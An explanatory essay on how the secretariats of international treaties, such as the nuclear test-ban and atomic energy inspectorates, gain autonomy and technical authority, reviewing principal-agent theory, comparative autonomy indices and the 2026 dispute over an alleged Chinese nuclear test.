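# When treaty secretariats gain real autonomy and technical authority

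## What a treaty secretariat is and how it can become independent

A treaty secretariat is the permanent staff of international civil servants who serve an agreement between governments, such as a treaty on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons or the climate. They run the member states' meetings, handle the reports that members owe one another and, under some treaties, check whether members are complying. Formally, the secretariat carries out what the members decide. The members set its mandate through the treaty text and later decisions on what the staff must, may and may not do. They also fund the secretariat and can overrule it.

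Even so, some secretariats come to form their own judgements and announce them on matters as sensitive as a suspected nuclear test, and governments then have to respond. Others never do more than take notes. In 1973 the political scientists Robert Cox and Harold Jacobson observed that international organisations, once founded, "take on a life of their own" (quoted in Venzke (2008), *International Bureaucracies from a Political Science Perspective*). Why states tolerate this, and how far it can go, matters for any new monitoring body, including those proposed for artificial intelligence.

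### Three organs, and who decides what

The treaties on weapons of mass destruction show the usual structure. *The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement* (Findlay, 2020) compares the three standing inspectorates. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) polices the ban on chemical arms, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) monitors the globe for nuclear explosions. Each has a conference of all members, a smaller executive council or board, and a secretariat under an elected head. The conference and the council are governing bodies, where representatives of the member states vote. The conference ranks highest in law, but Findlay, a former Australian diplomat, thinks the smaller body matters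 more in practice because it deals with suspected violations.

*Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (CTBTO, 2022) divides the work among the secretariat, the Executive Council and the Conference. The secretariat drafts the annual budget, the Council considers it and the Conference adopts it. The Conference appoints the Director-General on the Council's recommendation, for a four-year term that can be renewed once. The Council supervises the secretariat and must approve its operational manuals. No state has a veto, but at least a third of each region's Council seats go to countries that stand out for nuclear capability, monitoring stations, expertise or budget share.

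The same treaty protects the staff. They may not take instructions from any government, and every member promises not to try to influence them. Many organisations have a similar clause, close to Article 100 of the UN Charter. Venzke concludes that states generally break their promise not to influence staff, while most accounts by practitioners describe officials who are loyal to the organisation but still feel national influence.

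When evidence of a violation turns up, the secretariat's staff analyse it and decide among themselves how seriously to take it and whether to alert their head. The governing body, not the staff, decides whether the state broke the treaty. Findlay compares this judgement to an impeachment, which is political in substance though its language is judicial. The treaties offer few penalties beyond the loss of votes or assistance, so the worst cases go to the UN Security Council, which can impose binding sanctions but where the five permanent members have a veto. Sometimes the Council cannot agree and sends the problem back to the secretariat with a demand for more verification.

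The three inspectorates differ most in how a case gets started. The table follows Findlay's account.

| | IAEA | OPCW | CTBTO (once the treaty is in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members | General Conference | Conference of the States Parties | Conference of the States Parties |
| Smaller body | Board of Governors, 35 states | Executive Council, 41 states | Executive Council, 51 states |
| Who formally brings a suspected violation | The Director General, to the Board | A member state | A member state |
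| Inspection on suspicion | The secretariat can seek one without asking the Board | Goes ahead at a state's request unless three quarters of the Council vote to stop it | Goes ahead at a state's request only if the Council votes for it |

The lower two rows concern the right of initiative, which is the power to open an inquiry, request access or report a problem without waiting for a state to ask. IAEA staff have considerable power of this kind. Staff at the other two bodies formally have little, though Findlay notes that they can informally raise a suspicion with member states.

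### Autonomy, influence and technical authority

People who call a secretariat "independent" or "powerful" may mean any of several things, which do not always go together.

Autonomy is a secretariat's ability to form its own judgement and act on it without a member state's permission. Influence is the effect on states' decisions or actions that can be traced to the secretariat. Findlay makes nearly the same distinction, between "agency", an organisation's ability to pursue its mandate with as much autonomy and capacity as possible, and influence over international outcomes. He separates the two to point out that a secretariat that simply does its job may go unnoticed.

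A secretariat can act autonomously and still have little influence on the state that matters most. The test ban secretariat detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests and published its findings without needing any government's permission, but North Korea kept testing. The staff of the World Trade Organization (WTO) had less freedom but more influence. Members believe they should run the WTO, and its secretariat is supposed to provide little more than a framework for their talks. Yet during a long stalemate in the Uruguay Round of trade negotiations, the staff drafted a text that became the reference point for everyone's discussions. Venzke presents this as autonomous action, but the staff acted cautiously and at least some members had tacitly accepted their doing so, which means their autonomy was narrow.

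A secretariat has technical authority to the extent that states accept its factual findings or feel bound to answer them. If a government accepts every measurement in a report but still does nothing, the secretariat has technical authority but no influence. The strongest evidence of technical authority is that states accept findings that go against their own interests, since any state will quote a finding that helps it.

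*Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes autonomy from discretion. Discretion is leeway that states grant on purpose, by setting the goal and leaving the method to the staff. Autonomy is the room to act independently that remains after states have applied all their controls. The UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion because they could choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence. In the view of Hawkins and colleagues, they had little autonomy, because the United States and other Security Council members kept pressing them for particular results. Measuring autonomy from the wording of mandates alone would miss this kind of pressure.

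### Why states delegate, and what they keep hold of

The most common explanation of secretariat independence comes from economics. When a client hires a lawyer, the client is the "principal" and the lawyer is the "agent". Hawkins and colleagues define delegation as a conditional grant of authority from a principal to an agent that is limited in time or scope and that the principal can revoke. On this definition, a secretariat's principals are its member states. A campaign group or a company may pressure the staff, but it is not a principal because it did not grant their authority and cannot withdraw it.

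According to the theory, governments delegate partly because a specialised staff does frequent, repetitive, expert work better than each government could alone. A neutral agent can also settle disputes, make promises more credible, or break a deadlock by proposing a text. It can do things that would look illegitimate if one powerful state did them alone, which the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal call "laundering".

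Another motive is the wish for information, for which Venzke finds the strongest support in arms control. The situation there resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose every party to a test ban would rather nobody tested than everybody did, but each would gain most by testing in secret while the others abstain. Each then wants to know what the others are doing, and none will take a rival's word for it. A common monitor can provide that information, but it helps only if the members believe it, and they will not believe a monitor that repeats whatever its largest funder tells it. The states therefore want the monitor to have some autonomy.

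Next, the secretariat comes to know more than its member states. Its staff work on one subject for years, while diplomats move on to new postings and many delegations in Vienna cover several organisations at once. Findlay reports that few delegations have time for long budget papers or technical reports. The IAEA's Statute widens the gap by keeping confidential inspection material even from member states. But a secretariat can also lose knowledge when staff retire or reach the end of their contracts, and Findlay finds that none of the three inspectorates is good at retaining it.

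An agent that knows more than its principals can do things they would not have chosen. Hawkins and colleagues call this "agency slack" and divide it into shirking, where the agent does less work than it should, and slippage, where it bends policy towards its own preferences. Slack is unwelcome behaviour, whereas autonomy is only the room to act, so a secretariat can have plenty of autonomy and use all of it in ways its members like.

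States know about this risk and keep controls in hand. The main ones all appear in the test ban treaty:

- **Budget.** The members adopt it every year and can refuse to let it grow.
- **Appointments.** A head who hopes for a second term has reason not to offend the states that vote on it. A head may also lose the job early, as the OPCW's first Director-General did in 2002.
- **Reporting duties.** The secretariat drafts an annual report on how the treaty is working, and the Council can ask for others.
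- **Mandate revision.** The Conference can issue guidelines to the secretariat at any time, and members can amend the treaty, which is slower.

These controls are incomplete, however. Enforcing them takes money and attention, so past some point member states do better to tolerate a little slack than to police it. Member states also disagree among themselves. In the test ban treaty's Executive Council, a decision on substance needs the votes of two thirds of all 51 members, or 34, so 18 states can block an instruction to the secretariat by voting against it or staying away. This protects the staff from a hostile majority of fewer than 34, but it also lets 18 states block something the staff need, such as approval of a new manual.

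Secretariats can widen the gaps in their members' control. Venzke lists several methods: meeting every formal reporting duty without revealing much, working through non-binding guidelines that no parliament has to ratify, interpreting a vague mandate broadly, and finding allies outside the membership. Findlay describes secretariat heads who trade one group's demands against another's, or who have reforms ready when a crisis weakens resistance. He warns that openly seeking more power usually backfires unless key members already support it. He also observes that mandates rarely shrink, because members find it easier to add a task than to agree on which one to drop.

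### Two other explanations

Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore think this theory leaves out something basic. It compares what the agent wants with what the principal wants. That is easy for a lawyer, who has a career and interests before any client walks in. But a secretariat gets its existence and its mission statement from its principals, so it is unclear what it could want that they do not. In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), Barnett and Finnemore find the stock answer, that bureaucracies want bigger budgets and more turf, weak. Many NATO officials, for instance, opposed the alliance's enlargement.

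Barnett and Finnemore's own answer draws on the sociologist Max Weber. Bureaucracies have authority because modern people think it right to obey impersonal rules, and because bureaucrats have expertise that others lack. Neither source of authority depends on the continued goodwill of the states that founded the organisation. Officials use this authority to classify people and events. The staff of the UN refugee agency strongly influence who counts as a refugee, and people's lives depend on the decision. A monitoring secretariat does something similar when it decides whether a tremor is "consistent with" a nuclear explosion. Barnett and Finnemore add that this power depends on officials appearing to be neutral technicians who merely serve, and that officials lose standing once people see them as political actors. The same devotion to rules can make an organisation rigid and distract it from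 its purpose, which is the "pathology" in the paper's title.

Both theories hold that expertise matters, but they look for the causes of autonomy in different places. A principal–agent theorist examines the contract and how well the members can monitor and punish the secretariat. Barnett and Finnemore would ask who outside the governing body believes the staff, and why. If they are right, a budget cut may cripple a secretariat's work without reducing its credibility, while one partisan statement could do that credibility lasting harm even if the secretariat is fully funded. They acknowledge that their approach explains how certain behaviour is possible or likely, but does not yield laws of the form "if X, then Y". It is therefore poor at predicting which secretariats will become independent, and when.

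Realists, who explain world politics by the power of states, doubt that secretariat independence matters much. Susan Strange wrote a great deal about information as power, but still held that international organisations are simply the agents of states. John Mearsheimer argued that institutions have no independent effect on how states behave. On this view, a secretariat seems free only until a great power objects.

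Findlay largely agrees with them. He writes that international organisations are "no match" for the strongest states, and that a secretariat cannot survive the complete loss of a major power's confidence. But he also notes that great powers, though they bully these bodies, rarely try to close them down, because they find them useful for containing rivalry and have to bargain with others over how they run. Barnett and Finnemore reply that they know of no detailed study that found an international organisation to be a passive tool. This answers the claim that secretariats have no agendas, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that great powers get their way whenever they care about the outcome. Only cases where a finding went against a great power's wishes can settle that second claim.

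### The test ban secretariat

The secretariat of the test ban treaty is a good case for testing these theories because its legal position is very weak. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996, but it takes effect only after 44 named states have all ratified it. By February 2026, 187 states had signed and 178 had ratified, with nine of the 44 still missing (CTBTO, 2026). Eight of the nine, including the United States and China, never ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 (Arms Control Association, *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT*, 2026). Until all 44 ratify, a Preparatory Commission of the signatories employs a provisional secretariat, and nobody can make a legally binding judgement that a state has broken the treaty.

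The provisional staff built the monitoring network anyway. Of the 337 planned facilities, 307 are operating. They detect shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive traces, and send the data by satellite to the secretariat's International Data Centre in Vienna.

Findlay reports that most member states choose not to receive all the data because they cannot handle or analyse them. That leaves the secretariat and a few states as the only real users, and only the secretariat has the full historical record together with live data from every technology. It keeps this knowledge advantage without the secrecy that Weber expected bureaucracies to use. It offers its data to members, but using the data takes seismologists and computing that most foreign ministries do not have.

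The staff have used this position. They reported publicly on North Korea's tests although North Korea never signed the treaty. They also promoted the network for tsunami warning after the 2004 Indian Ocean disaster, which won them supporters among scientists and emergency services and helped to maintain funding. According to Findlay, the statements on North Korea succeeded because the country had almost no allies and had defied the Security Council, so criticizing it did the secretariat little harm.

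The secretariat faced a much harder case on 6 February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, accused China of having carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. China is a signatory and a permanent member of the Security Council. The secretariat's head, Robert Floyd, said the same day that the network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test explosion at the time of the alleged test, and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed the finding (CTBTO, 2026). Five days later, China's ambassador in Vienna cited this statement in his country's defence (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

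The United States maintained the charge. On 17 February a second official, Christopher Yeaw, put the event at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time with a magnitude of about 2.75, according to Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026). Floyd then added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) identified the station as PS23, in Kazakhstan. The system can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT (roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb) or more. These events were far smaller, and this data alone was not enough to determine their cause with confidence.

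So the secretariat had not cleared China, however the ambassador used its first statement. The United States alleged that China had muffled its tests by setting them off in large underground cavities. Liang cites a 2012 US National Academies of Sciences report that found a cavity in rock could reduce the apparent size of a blast by a factor of 20 to 40. By that estimate, a 300-tonne explosion would look like one of 8 to 15 tonnes, well below what the network can reliably identify. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation that examined the signal independently, could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. It found a pattern consistent with an explosion, but an earthquake can produce the same pattern, especially in data from a single good station.

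An on-site inspection might resolve such a dispute, but the secretariat has no power to carry one out. The treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force, and even then a member must request one and the Council must approve it. In the meantime, the staff practise inspections. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in an inspection exercise in Namibia, which prompted Kommersant's interview with Floyd, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

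This episode gives each theory some support. Floyd spoke within hours about one great power's accusation against another, without needing a governing body to vote on his words first. That is real autonomy, and it rested on data that few others could interpret. His technical authority is harder to judge. China quoted a finding that suited it, which is weak evidence of that authority. The United States did not treat Floyd's first statement as settling the matter, and it depends less on his network than most members do. *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that on 30 September 2026 the country set off conventional explosives underground in an experiment to improve its own detection of small nuclear blasts. A realist would add that the great powers have prevented inspections for thirty years simply by not ratifying the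 treaty.

Floyd also risked the secretariat's credibility. In October 2025, on the day President Trump said that the United States would resume nuclear testing, Floyd said in a statement that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion" on the planet (CTBTO, 2025). Four months later he was explaining the 500-tonne threshold. If Barnett and Finnemore are right about where a secretariat's authority comes from, this kind of overstatement harms a secretariat more than it would a government, because the staff have little to rely on besides their reputation for accuracy.

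### Staff, money and wording

*When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (2022) compared sixteen UN institutions and found two combinations of conditions that went with slack, meaning action that members did not want. One combined staffing rules that favour the secretariat with wide access to outside parties. The other combined the same kind of staffing rules with extensive delegated authority and a vague mandate. The staffing rules were not enough by themselves in either case. The result doesn't cover autonomy that members accept, but it still points to things that states settle when they set up a secretariat. Three of these recur in every case from the nuclear inspectors to the UN's scientific panel on AI.

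A secretariat's independence depends first on having staff whose technical judgement others respect, and on who employs them and for how long. Seconded staff, whom a government or institution lends out and goes on paying, bring skills the secretariat could not afford, but they may look to their home employer for their next job. Limits on tenure also have drawbacks. All three weapons inspectorates normally let staff go after seven years, a rule meant to keep the bureaucracy fresh and open to all nationalities. Findlay thinks the rule is unsuited to scientific work and wants it reformed. The OPCW applies it rigidly, while the other two can rehire people after a year away.

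Funding also affects a secretariat's independence. Assessed contributions are compulsory dues that members owe under an agreed scale. Voluntary contributions are gifts, which donors can "earmark" for a specific purpose. Findlay sees voluntary money as useful for filling gaps but open to the charge that donors are buying priorities, though this charge is weaker when the donors are many and varied. Assessed contributions are not entirely secure either. Under the test ban treaty, a member loses its vote only when its arrears (unpaid dues) reach two full years' worth, so a large contributor could withhold a great deal of money before facing any formal penalty.

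The last factor is the wording of the mandate. Staff have more room to interpret loose wording, while a reluctant state can cite tight wording to resist them. The test ban treaty has both kinds. Its list of the secretariat's verification tasks begins with "inter alia", so the list is not exhaustive. But the treaty also requires the organisation to verify "in the least intrusive manner possible" consistent with doing the job on time and efficiently. A government that did not want inspectors in a particular building could argue at length over that phrase.

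## What comparative research has measured

Researchers have compared secretariats with one another to find out how often theories about staff, money or the wording of mandates hold, since a single case, such as the test ban secretariat, can only illustrate a theory. Most of this work covers environmental, health and labour policy, so it is only indirect evidence about weapons inspectors.

### Nine environmental bureaucracies

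In 2000 the political scientists Frank Biermann and Bernd Siebenhüner began a comparison of international environmental bureaucracies, which they published in 2009 as *Managers of Global Change*. Their team studied nine bodies, four of which were the secretariats of the climate, biodiversity, desertification and ozone treaties. The others were the World Bank, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the International Maritime Organization, the UN Environment Programme and the Global Environment Facility.

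The team sorted the staff's influence into three kinds. Cognitive influence changes what people know or believe about a problem, normative influence shapes the rules that states negotiate, and executive influence helps governments carry out those rules. The desertification secretariat had cognitive influence. The team concluded that "desertification" would have been a less prominent idea if the staff had not kept promoting it.

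To explain why some bodies had more influence than others, the team looked at the problems they dealt with, their formal rules and resources, and their "people and procedures", including organisational culture and leadership. The problem and the people mattered most. Staff had little room to act where an issue was politically prominent and expensive for governments. Formal rules explained less. For example, the ozone and climate secretariats had broadly similar tasks on paper, yet the tiny ozone secretariat played a powerful role while the much larger climate secretariat did not.

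*Under what conditions does bureaucracy matter in the making of global public* (Ege, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) criticizes the category of cognitive influence for counting the spread of information as influence, rather than the effects of spreading it. Almost every secretariat circulates information, so under this definition researchers would struggle to find one without influence. They also could not test whether being well informed makes staff influential.

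Biermann looked back at the project in *Reflections on the Role of International Public Administrations in the Anthropocene* (2024) and wrote that the early studies had left many questions unanswered. He welcomed later work that separates a secretariat's formal autonomy from its informal working habits. He also asked to whom staff should answer once they have power of their own, a question the book had given little attention.

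### Scoring formal autonomy

The 2009 team had no uniform measure of autonomy to apply to every body. Michael Bauer and Jörn Ege built one. Bauer, Ege and Wagner (2017) applied it to twenty secretariats, including the nuclear inspectorate, in *Konzeptualisierung und Vergleich der Autonomie internationaler Verwaltungen*. They drew on treaties, budgets, staff rules and minutes they collected between 2012 and 2014.

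The index measures two kinds of autonomy. Autonomy of will is the staff's capacity to form their own preferences, which requires cohesion (the ability to act as one body) and differentiation (the ability to want something the member states do not). Autonomy of action is the capacity to carry out those preferences, which requires powers and resources. Each of these four components has two indicators, each scored from 0 to 1, so the total ranges from 0 to 8.

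| Component | Indicator | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Share of staff from the ten most common nationalities | 35% at UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency; 84% at the OECD |
| Cohesion | Share of staff with open-ended contracts | None at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE); about 90% at the International Maritime Organization |
| Differentiation | Share of the last five heads who had worked on the staff | Four of five at the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) |
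| Differentiation | How high research units stand in the hierarchy | High at the World Health Organization (WHO); low at the International Maritime Organization |
| Powers | Whether the head controls the agenda of the members' meetings | Yes at the WHO; no at the World Meteorological Organization |
| Powers | Whether the organisation can punish members | The UN scores 1; the OECD, which can only criticise in reports, scores 0 |
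| Resources | Staff per policy field | The European Central Bank, with about 1,600 staff in one field, scores 1 |
| Resources | Main source of income | Self-financing, as at the World Bank, scores 1; compulsory dues 0.5; earmarked gifts, as at the WHO, 0 |

The FAO, for example, scores 0.8 for leadership because four of its last five heads had already worked there. Bauer and Ege assume that such a head will feel loyal to the organisation and defend the staff against political pressure. For staff size, they divide the FAO's total of about 3,000 by the seven policy fields it covers, which gives roughly 430 people per field. The FAO scores 0 because the score rises by a third for each full 500.

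Ege's team later compared four UN agencies. It scored each component of the index as present or absent and required both components for each half. The FAO counts as having autonomy of will, since it has cohesion and differentiation, but not autonomy of action, since it has powers without resources.

Some of the scores look odd. The WHO scores 0 for income because it depends mainly on earmarked gifts, yet the later comparison lists it as having independent resources, so its staff size must have offset its income score. The cohesion indicators also suit inspectorates poorly. A body that recruits from many countries to look impartial loses points for it, and one that makes staff leave after seven years, as the weapons inspectorates normally do, loses more for lacking permanent contracts. These practices may well weaken the staff as a group, but wide recruitment could also make states more willing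 to accept their findings, which the index doesn't measure.

### Whether autonomous secretariats change policy

Ege and colleagues tested whether an index of formal autonomy has predictive value, using seventeen decisions by the FAO, the WHO, UNESCO and the International Labour Organization (ILO). They drew on documents and 69 interviews with staff, member states and outside groups. The decisions ranged from guidelines on soil management to a convention on recognising university degrees.

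The researchers scored influence on a four-point scale from 0 to 1. A secretariat that had a clear preference but did nothing about it got 0, and one that argued for its preference without success got 0.33. The score was 0.66 if the final text reflected part of what the staff wanted, and 1 if it reflected most of it. The researchers also recorded whether each decision was complex, meaning it required specialist knowledge, and whether it was contested, meaning members disagreed about goals as well as methods.

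With seventeen cases an ordinary statistical regression would tell little. The team instead used qualitative comparative analysis, which groups cases by their combination of conditions and looks for combinations that go reliably with the outcome. Staff had influence in eleven decisions, and three combinations accounted for nine of them:

- **Autonomy of will and a complex issue.** When the FAO wrote its 2017 climate strategy, its managers controlled the draft throughout, and member states only asked some questions at the end.
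- **Autonomy of will and a contested issue.** Before a 2014 declaration on nutrition, FAO staff moved the discussion from food security to whole food systems. Countries with strong food industries resisted, and the staff won agreement by consulting widely and giving way on minor points.
- **An issue both complex and contested.** Here even a weak secretariat could succeed. After the Rana Plaza garment factories collapsed in Bangladesh, ILO staff published a report on gaps in the rules for supply chains. They then got a paragraph into the 2016 resolution asking the ILO to review its own standards.

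In all six decisions where the staff had no influence, the secretariat lacked autonomy of will. Autonomy of action seemed to make no difference, which surprised the researchers. *Conditions of Influence*, a companion chapter by Bauer, Ege and Wagner, concludes that governments can keep a secretariat from shaping policy just by limiting its ability to form its own preferences.

The data are too limited to support that lesson. Only the FAO had autonomy of will, and it influenced all five of its decisions, so anything else that sets the FAO apart could explain the result just as well. If influence were unrelated to autonomy of will, there would still be about a 7% chance that all six failures fell among the other three agencies' twelve decisions. Even that figure overstates the strength of the evidence, because decisions taken in one organisation are not independent of each other. The comparison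 is really between four organisations, and the one with autonomy of will had a one-in-four chance of ranking first by luck alone.

The finding on autonomy of action is weaker still. None of the four agencies had both kinds of autonomy, so the study could not show what difference powers and money make to a secretariat that also has autonomy of will. The team had planned to include the OECD, which has both, but too few people there answered the survey. Ege and colleagues acknowledge these limits and confine their results to long-established UN agencies in social policy.

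Formal autonomy also predicts little about how staff behave from day to day. *Means of Bureaucratic Influence* (Bauer, Eckhard and colleagues, 2024) compared the formal autonomy index with "administrative styles" in nine secretariats, using 124 interviews from 2015 to 2017. Entrepreneurial staff look for new problems, build support and push proposals, while servant staff wait for requests. In most of the nine, the level of formal autonomy did not match how entrepreneurial the staff were.

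The UN refugee agency had little formal autonomy but an entrepreneurial staff. Officials at the ILO, UNESCO and the OECD had more autonomy but mostly worked in a servant style, waiting to be asked. One at the ILO said, "we are the pen holders, we do as told". Only the International Monetary Fund clearly combined high autonomy with an entrepreneurial style. No secretariat clearly combined low autonomy with a servant style, although the OSCE came close. Bauer and colleagues suggest that staff with little formal autonomy may have to show initiative to justify their existence, while staff in a more secure position can wait to be asked.

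This comparison also exposes a weakness in the index, which is that its results depend on how the scores are combined. The 2022 study classed the ILO and UNESCO as lacking both kinds of autonomy, while the 2024 chapter credits them with relatively substantial autonomy, using largely the same data. The 2024 chapter adds up the eight scores, whereas the 2022 study requires both components of each half of the index, so a body that is strong on one component and weak on the other does well only under the 2024 method. Readers should therefore check how the researchers combined the scores before relying on a ranking of secretariats.

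### The climate secretariat's straitjacket

The secretariat of the UN climate convention has a narrow mandate. The 1992 treaty requires it to arrange meetings, compile and pass on governments' reports, and do whatever else the parties assign to it. Per-Olof Busch studied the secretariat for the 2009 book and concluded that it lived "in a straitjacket". Governments were so divided over climate policy, and watched the staff so closely, that the secretariat could not develop its own policy agenda.

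According to Biermann, later research by Thomas Hickmann and colleagues found that the secretariat worked its way out of the straitjacket after the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, which many people regarded as a disaster. It now has around 500 staff and a budget of about 90 million dollars a year. Hickmann's team calls it an "orchestrator" because its staff bring citizens' groups and local movements into climate policy, and so work partly outside the negotiations between governments.

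Other research examines how the climate and biodiversity secretariats seek negotiators' attention. A secretariat can offer delegates neutral, authoritative information, which is most useful to small countries with few experts of their own. But Mareike Well and colleagues argue that the secretariat must first get delegates to notice it. Researchers in this group also use social network analysis. They survey people involved in the negotiations about whom they deal with, then map the answers to see whether the secretariat is near the centre of the network.

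The two accounts differ partly because circumstances changed. After Copenhagen, governments no longer provided collective leadership, and Biermann says that the secretariat became more independent with their permission. Its mandate in the treaty stayed the same, so the wording of that mandate cannot explain the change. Governments can also withdraw such permission more easily than they can change a treaty article.

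The researchers also examined different questions. Busch asked whether staff could pursue their own policy among governments, whereas network studies measure whom people contact and listen to. A central position gives staff an opportunity to influence others, but staff can be central merely because they pass on messages. Showing that negotiators pay attention to the secretariat does not meet the test that Ege's team set, which is whether any agreement would have read differently without it. The later studies are good evidence that the staff became more active and better connected, but weaker evidence that they now change what governments decide.

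Busch's finding also fits poorly with Ege's third combination. Climate negotiations in the 2000s were both complex and contested, so even a weak secretariat should have had a chance to influence them. Disagreement among members seems able to help staff by leaving gaps they can fill with a compromise, as at the ILO, or to hinder them by making every government suspicious of any move they make. Ege and colleagues found earlier research so divided on this point that they made no prediction.

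### Donors and nationalities

Ege and Bauer (2017), in *How Financial Resources Affect the Autonomy of International Public Administrations*, describe voluntary contributions, often earmarked, as an indispensable source of revenue for international organisations, especially in the UN. They add that scholars regularly study the reasons for this trend, which is a separate question from how the money affects the staff's independence.

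Figures on who funds secretariats are easy to find. Biermann cites work by Lynn Wagner and Pamela Chasek showing that Germany, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States provide 77 percent of the income of the UN-backed science panel on biodiversity. The UN climate science panel, which is separate from the climate secretariat, gets 95 percent of its income from seventeen countries. The donors do not make their funding conditional on the scientists' conclusions, but Biermann wonders what would happen if an assessment strongly contradicted their interests. Income shares alone are not enough to answer this, because they measure how exposed a secretariat is to pressure but not whether anyone has applied it.

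In interviews with Bauer and colleagues, one official at the UN refugee agency said it relied on some twenty countries for its money and could not ignore them. Another said that staff were "not at all averse to conflict", and a third said that they criticised a government in public only after trying every private route. If these accounts are accurate, dependence on donors affects how the staff argue more than what they argue for. But officials have reason to describe themselves as principled, and the chapter does not compare their accounts with the agency's actions.

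The seventeen UN decisions show no simple link between money and influence either. The FAO shaped all five of its decisions, although the researchers classed it as lacking independent resources. The WHO, which is funded mainly by earmarked donations, shaped two of its four. In the other two, members already agreed on what to do, so the staff had little to push for. Earmarking may instead determine which projects get staff and money, an effect that a study of adopted texts would miss.

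In the autonomy index, shared nationality counts as a strength because it helps staff act together. But Bauer and colleagues cite a growing body of research on how states seek posts for their nationals and use them to gain control and influence. Both could be true at the OECD, where ten nationalities make up 84 percent of the staff. Its staff would score as cohesive on the index, but a government outside the ten might see the organisation as belonging to those countries.

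Either effect depends on whether officials keep their national outlook. In their 2017 article, Bauer and colleagues cite older research in which this outlook largely persisted and newer studies in which working for an international body changed it. The index counts permanent contracts but does not record secondment or who pays each official, so it cannot distinguish an official on a fixed-term contract from one on loan from a ministry.

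### Problems of measurement and cause

Influence is hard to observe because no one can see what would have been decided without the staff. Ege's team dealt with this by comparing what the staff wanted with the final text and tracing what they did in between. The method works best when staff state their wishes openly, and many avoid doing so. While UNESCO's members negotiated the convention on university degrees, some of them suspected that the secretariat was pursuing its own project, so the staff stayed carefully impartial. The study recorded no influence in this case, although the secretariat had prepared the first draft. If officials draw power from seeming neutral, as Barnett and Finnemore argued, the method will understate the influence of the secretariats that are best at seeming so. Ege and colleagues accept that they are more likely to underestimate influence than to overestimate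 it.

Staff may also ask only for what they expect members to grant. The final text then matches their stated wishes even though they changed nothing, so comparing the two overstates their influence. Interviews can reduce this error only if staff admit to holding back.

The choice of cases creates further bias. Bauer and colleagues quote Busch's complaint that research on secretariats reports successes and seldom contrasts them with failures. Their study includes failures, but it left out any case where staff had acted without involving member states, reasoning that such cases could not test influence over members' decisions. This rule is reasonable for a study of negotiated texts, but it excludes the actions that matter most in a monitoring body. It would have excluded Robert Floyd's statement on the alleged Chinese test, for example. The result that autonomy of action makes no difference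 therefore provides little evidence about inspectors, who mainly produce factual findings that they may issue without a vote.

Even a perfect measure of influence would not show what causes it. States may give generous rules to a secretariat because they already trust it, and listen to it for the same reason. The rules and the influence would then be correlated without one causing the other. Ege and colleagues found some sign of this in cases their main analysis could not explain, where members' trust in the staff helped to account for influence in unfavourable conditions. Bauer and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had yet systematically explained why some secretariats have more autonomy than others. Early evidence suggested that autonomy of will depends on how well member states can control the staff, while autonomy of action depends on the policy field. If that is right, the index partly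 measures member states' ability to control the staff.

Research on regulators within countries, where cases are easier to find, has not settled how much actual independence depends on formal independence. Bauer and colleagues cite one study that found formal independence to be an important determinant and another that found it neither necessary nor sufficient.

Tana Johnson and Johannes Urpelainen offer a different reason why states give staff freedom. In a 2014 article on how new intergovernmental organisations are created, they argue that states will grant discretion even to bureaucrats who disagree with them when they need those bureaucrats' expertise, contrary to the usual expectation that governments give discretion to like-minded officials and closely control the others. Officials from existing organisations often know best how to design a new one, and a say in the design "sweetens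 the pot", in the words of the article's subtitle, by giving them a reason to use that knowledge.

This argument weakens the claim that autonomy merely reflects trust, since some secretariats would have autonomy despite distrust. But it introduces another possible common cause, because states that depend on experts to solve a difficult technical problem could both write looser rules and follow the experts' advice. Ege's team partly addressed this by recording how complex each decision was, but with four organisations it could not separate the effect of the rules from the effect of needing expertise.

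A comparison made at one point in time also cannot show whether trust, need or formal powers came first. Researchers would have to follow a single secretariat over decades to see whether states began to accept its findings before or after they strengthened its mandate.

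## The nuclear inspectorate: how the IAEA Secretariat's powers grew

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" are named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose staff have inspected nuclear plants under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) since the early 1970s. All but five of the treaty's member states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. For about twenty years, the agency's staff checked the nuclear material that governments declared. Since 1991 they have also judged whether those declarations are complete.

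Between the two periods, the staff and the Board of Governors reinterpreted the basic agreement, but the members did not rewrite it. The staff and the Board applied the new interpretation to North Korea, a hard case, and the Board accepted the Secretariat's findings there four years before it strengthened the written mandate with a new legal text.

### What the staff can do without the Board

Two documents define the Secretariat's mandate. The IAEA Statute of 1956 created the agency, and *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the model for its agreements with individual countries. Every NPT member without nuclear weapons must sign an agreement based on this model. Under these agreements, the staff apply "safeguards", which are checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful use to bombs.

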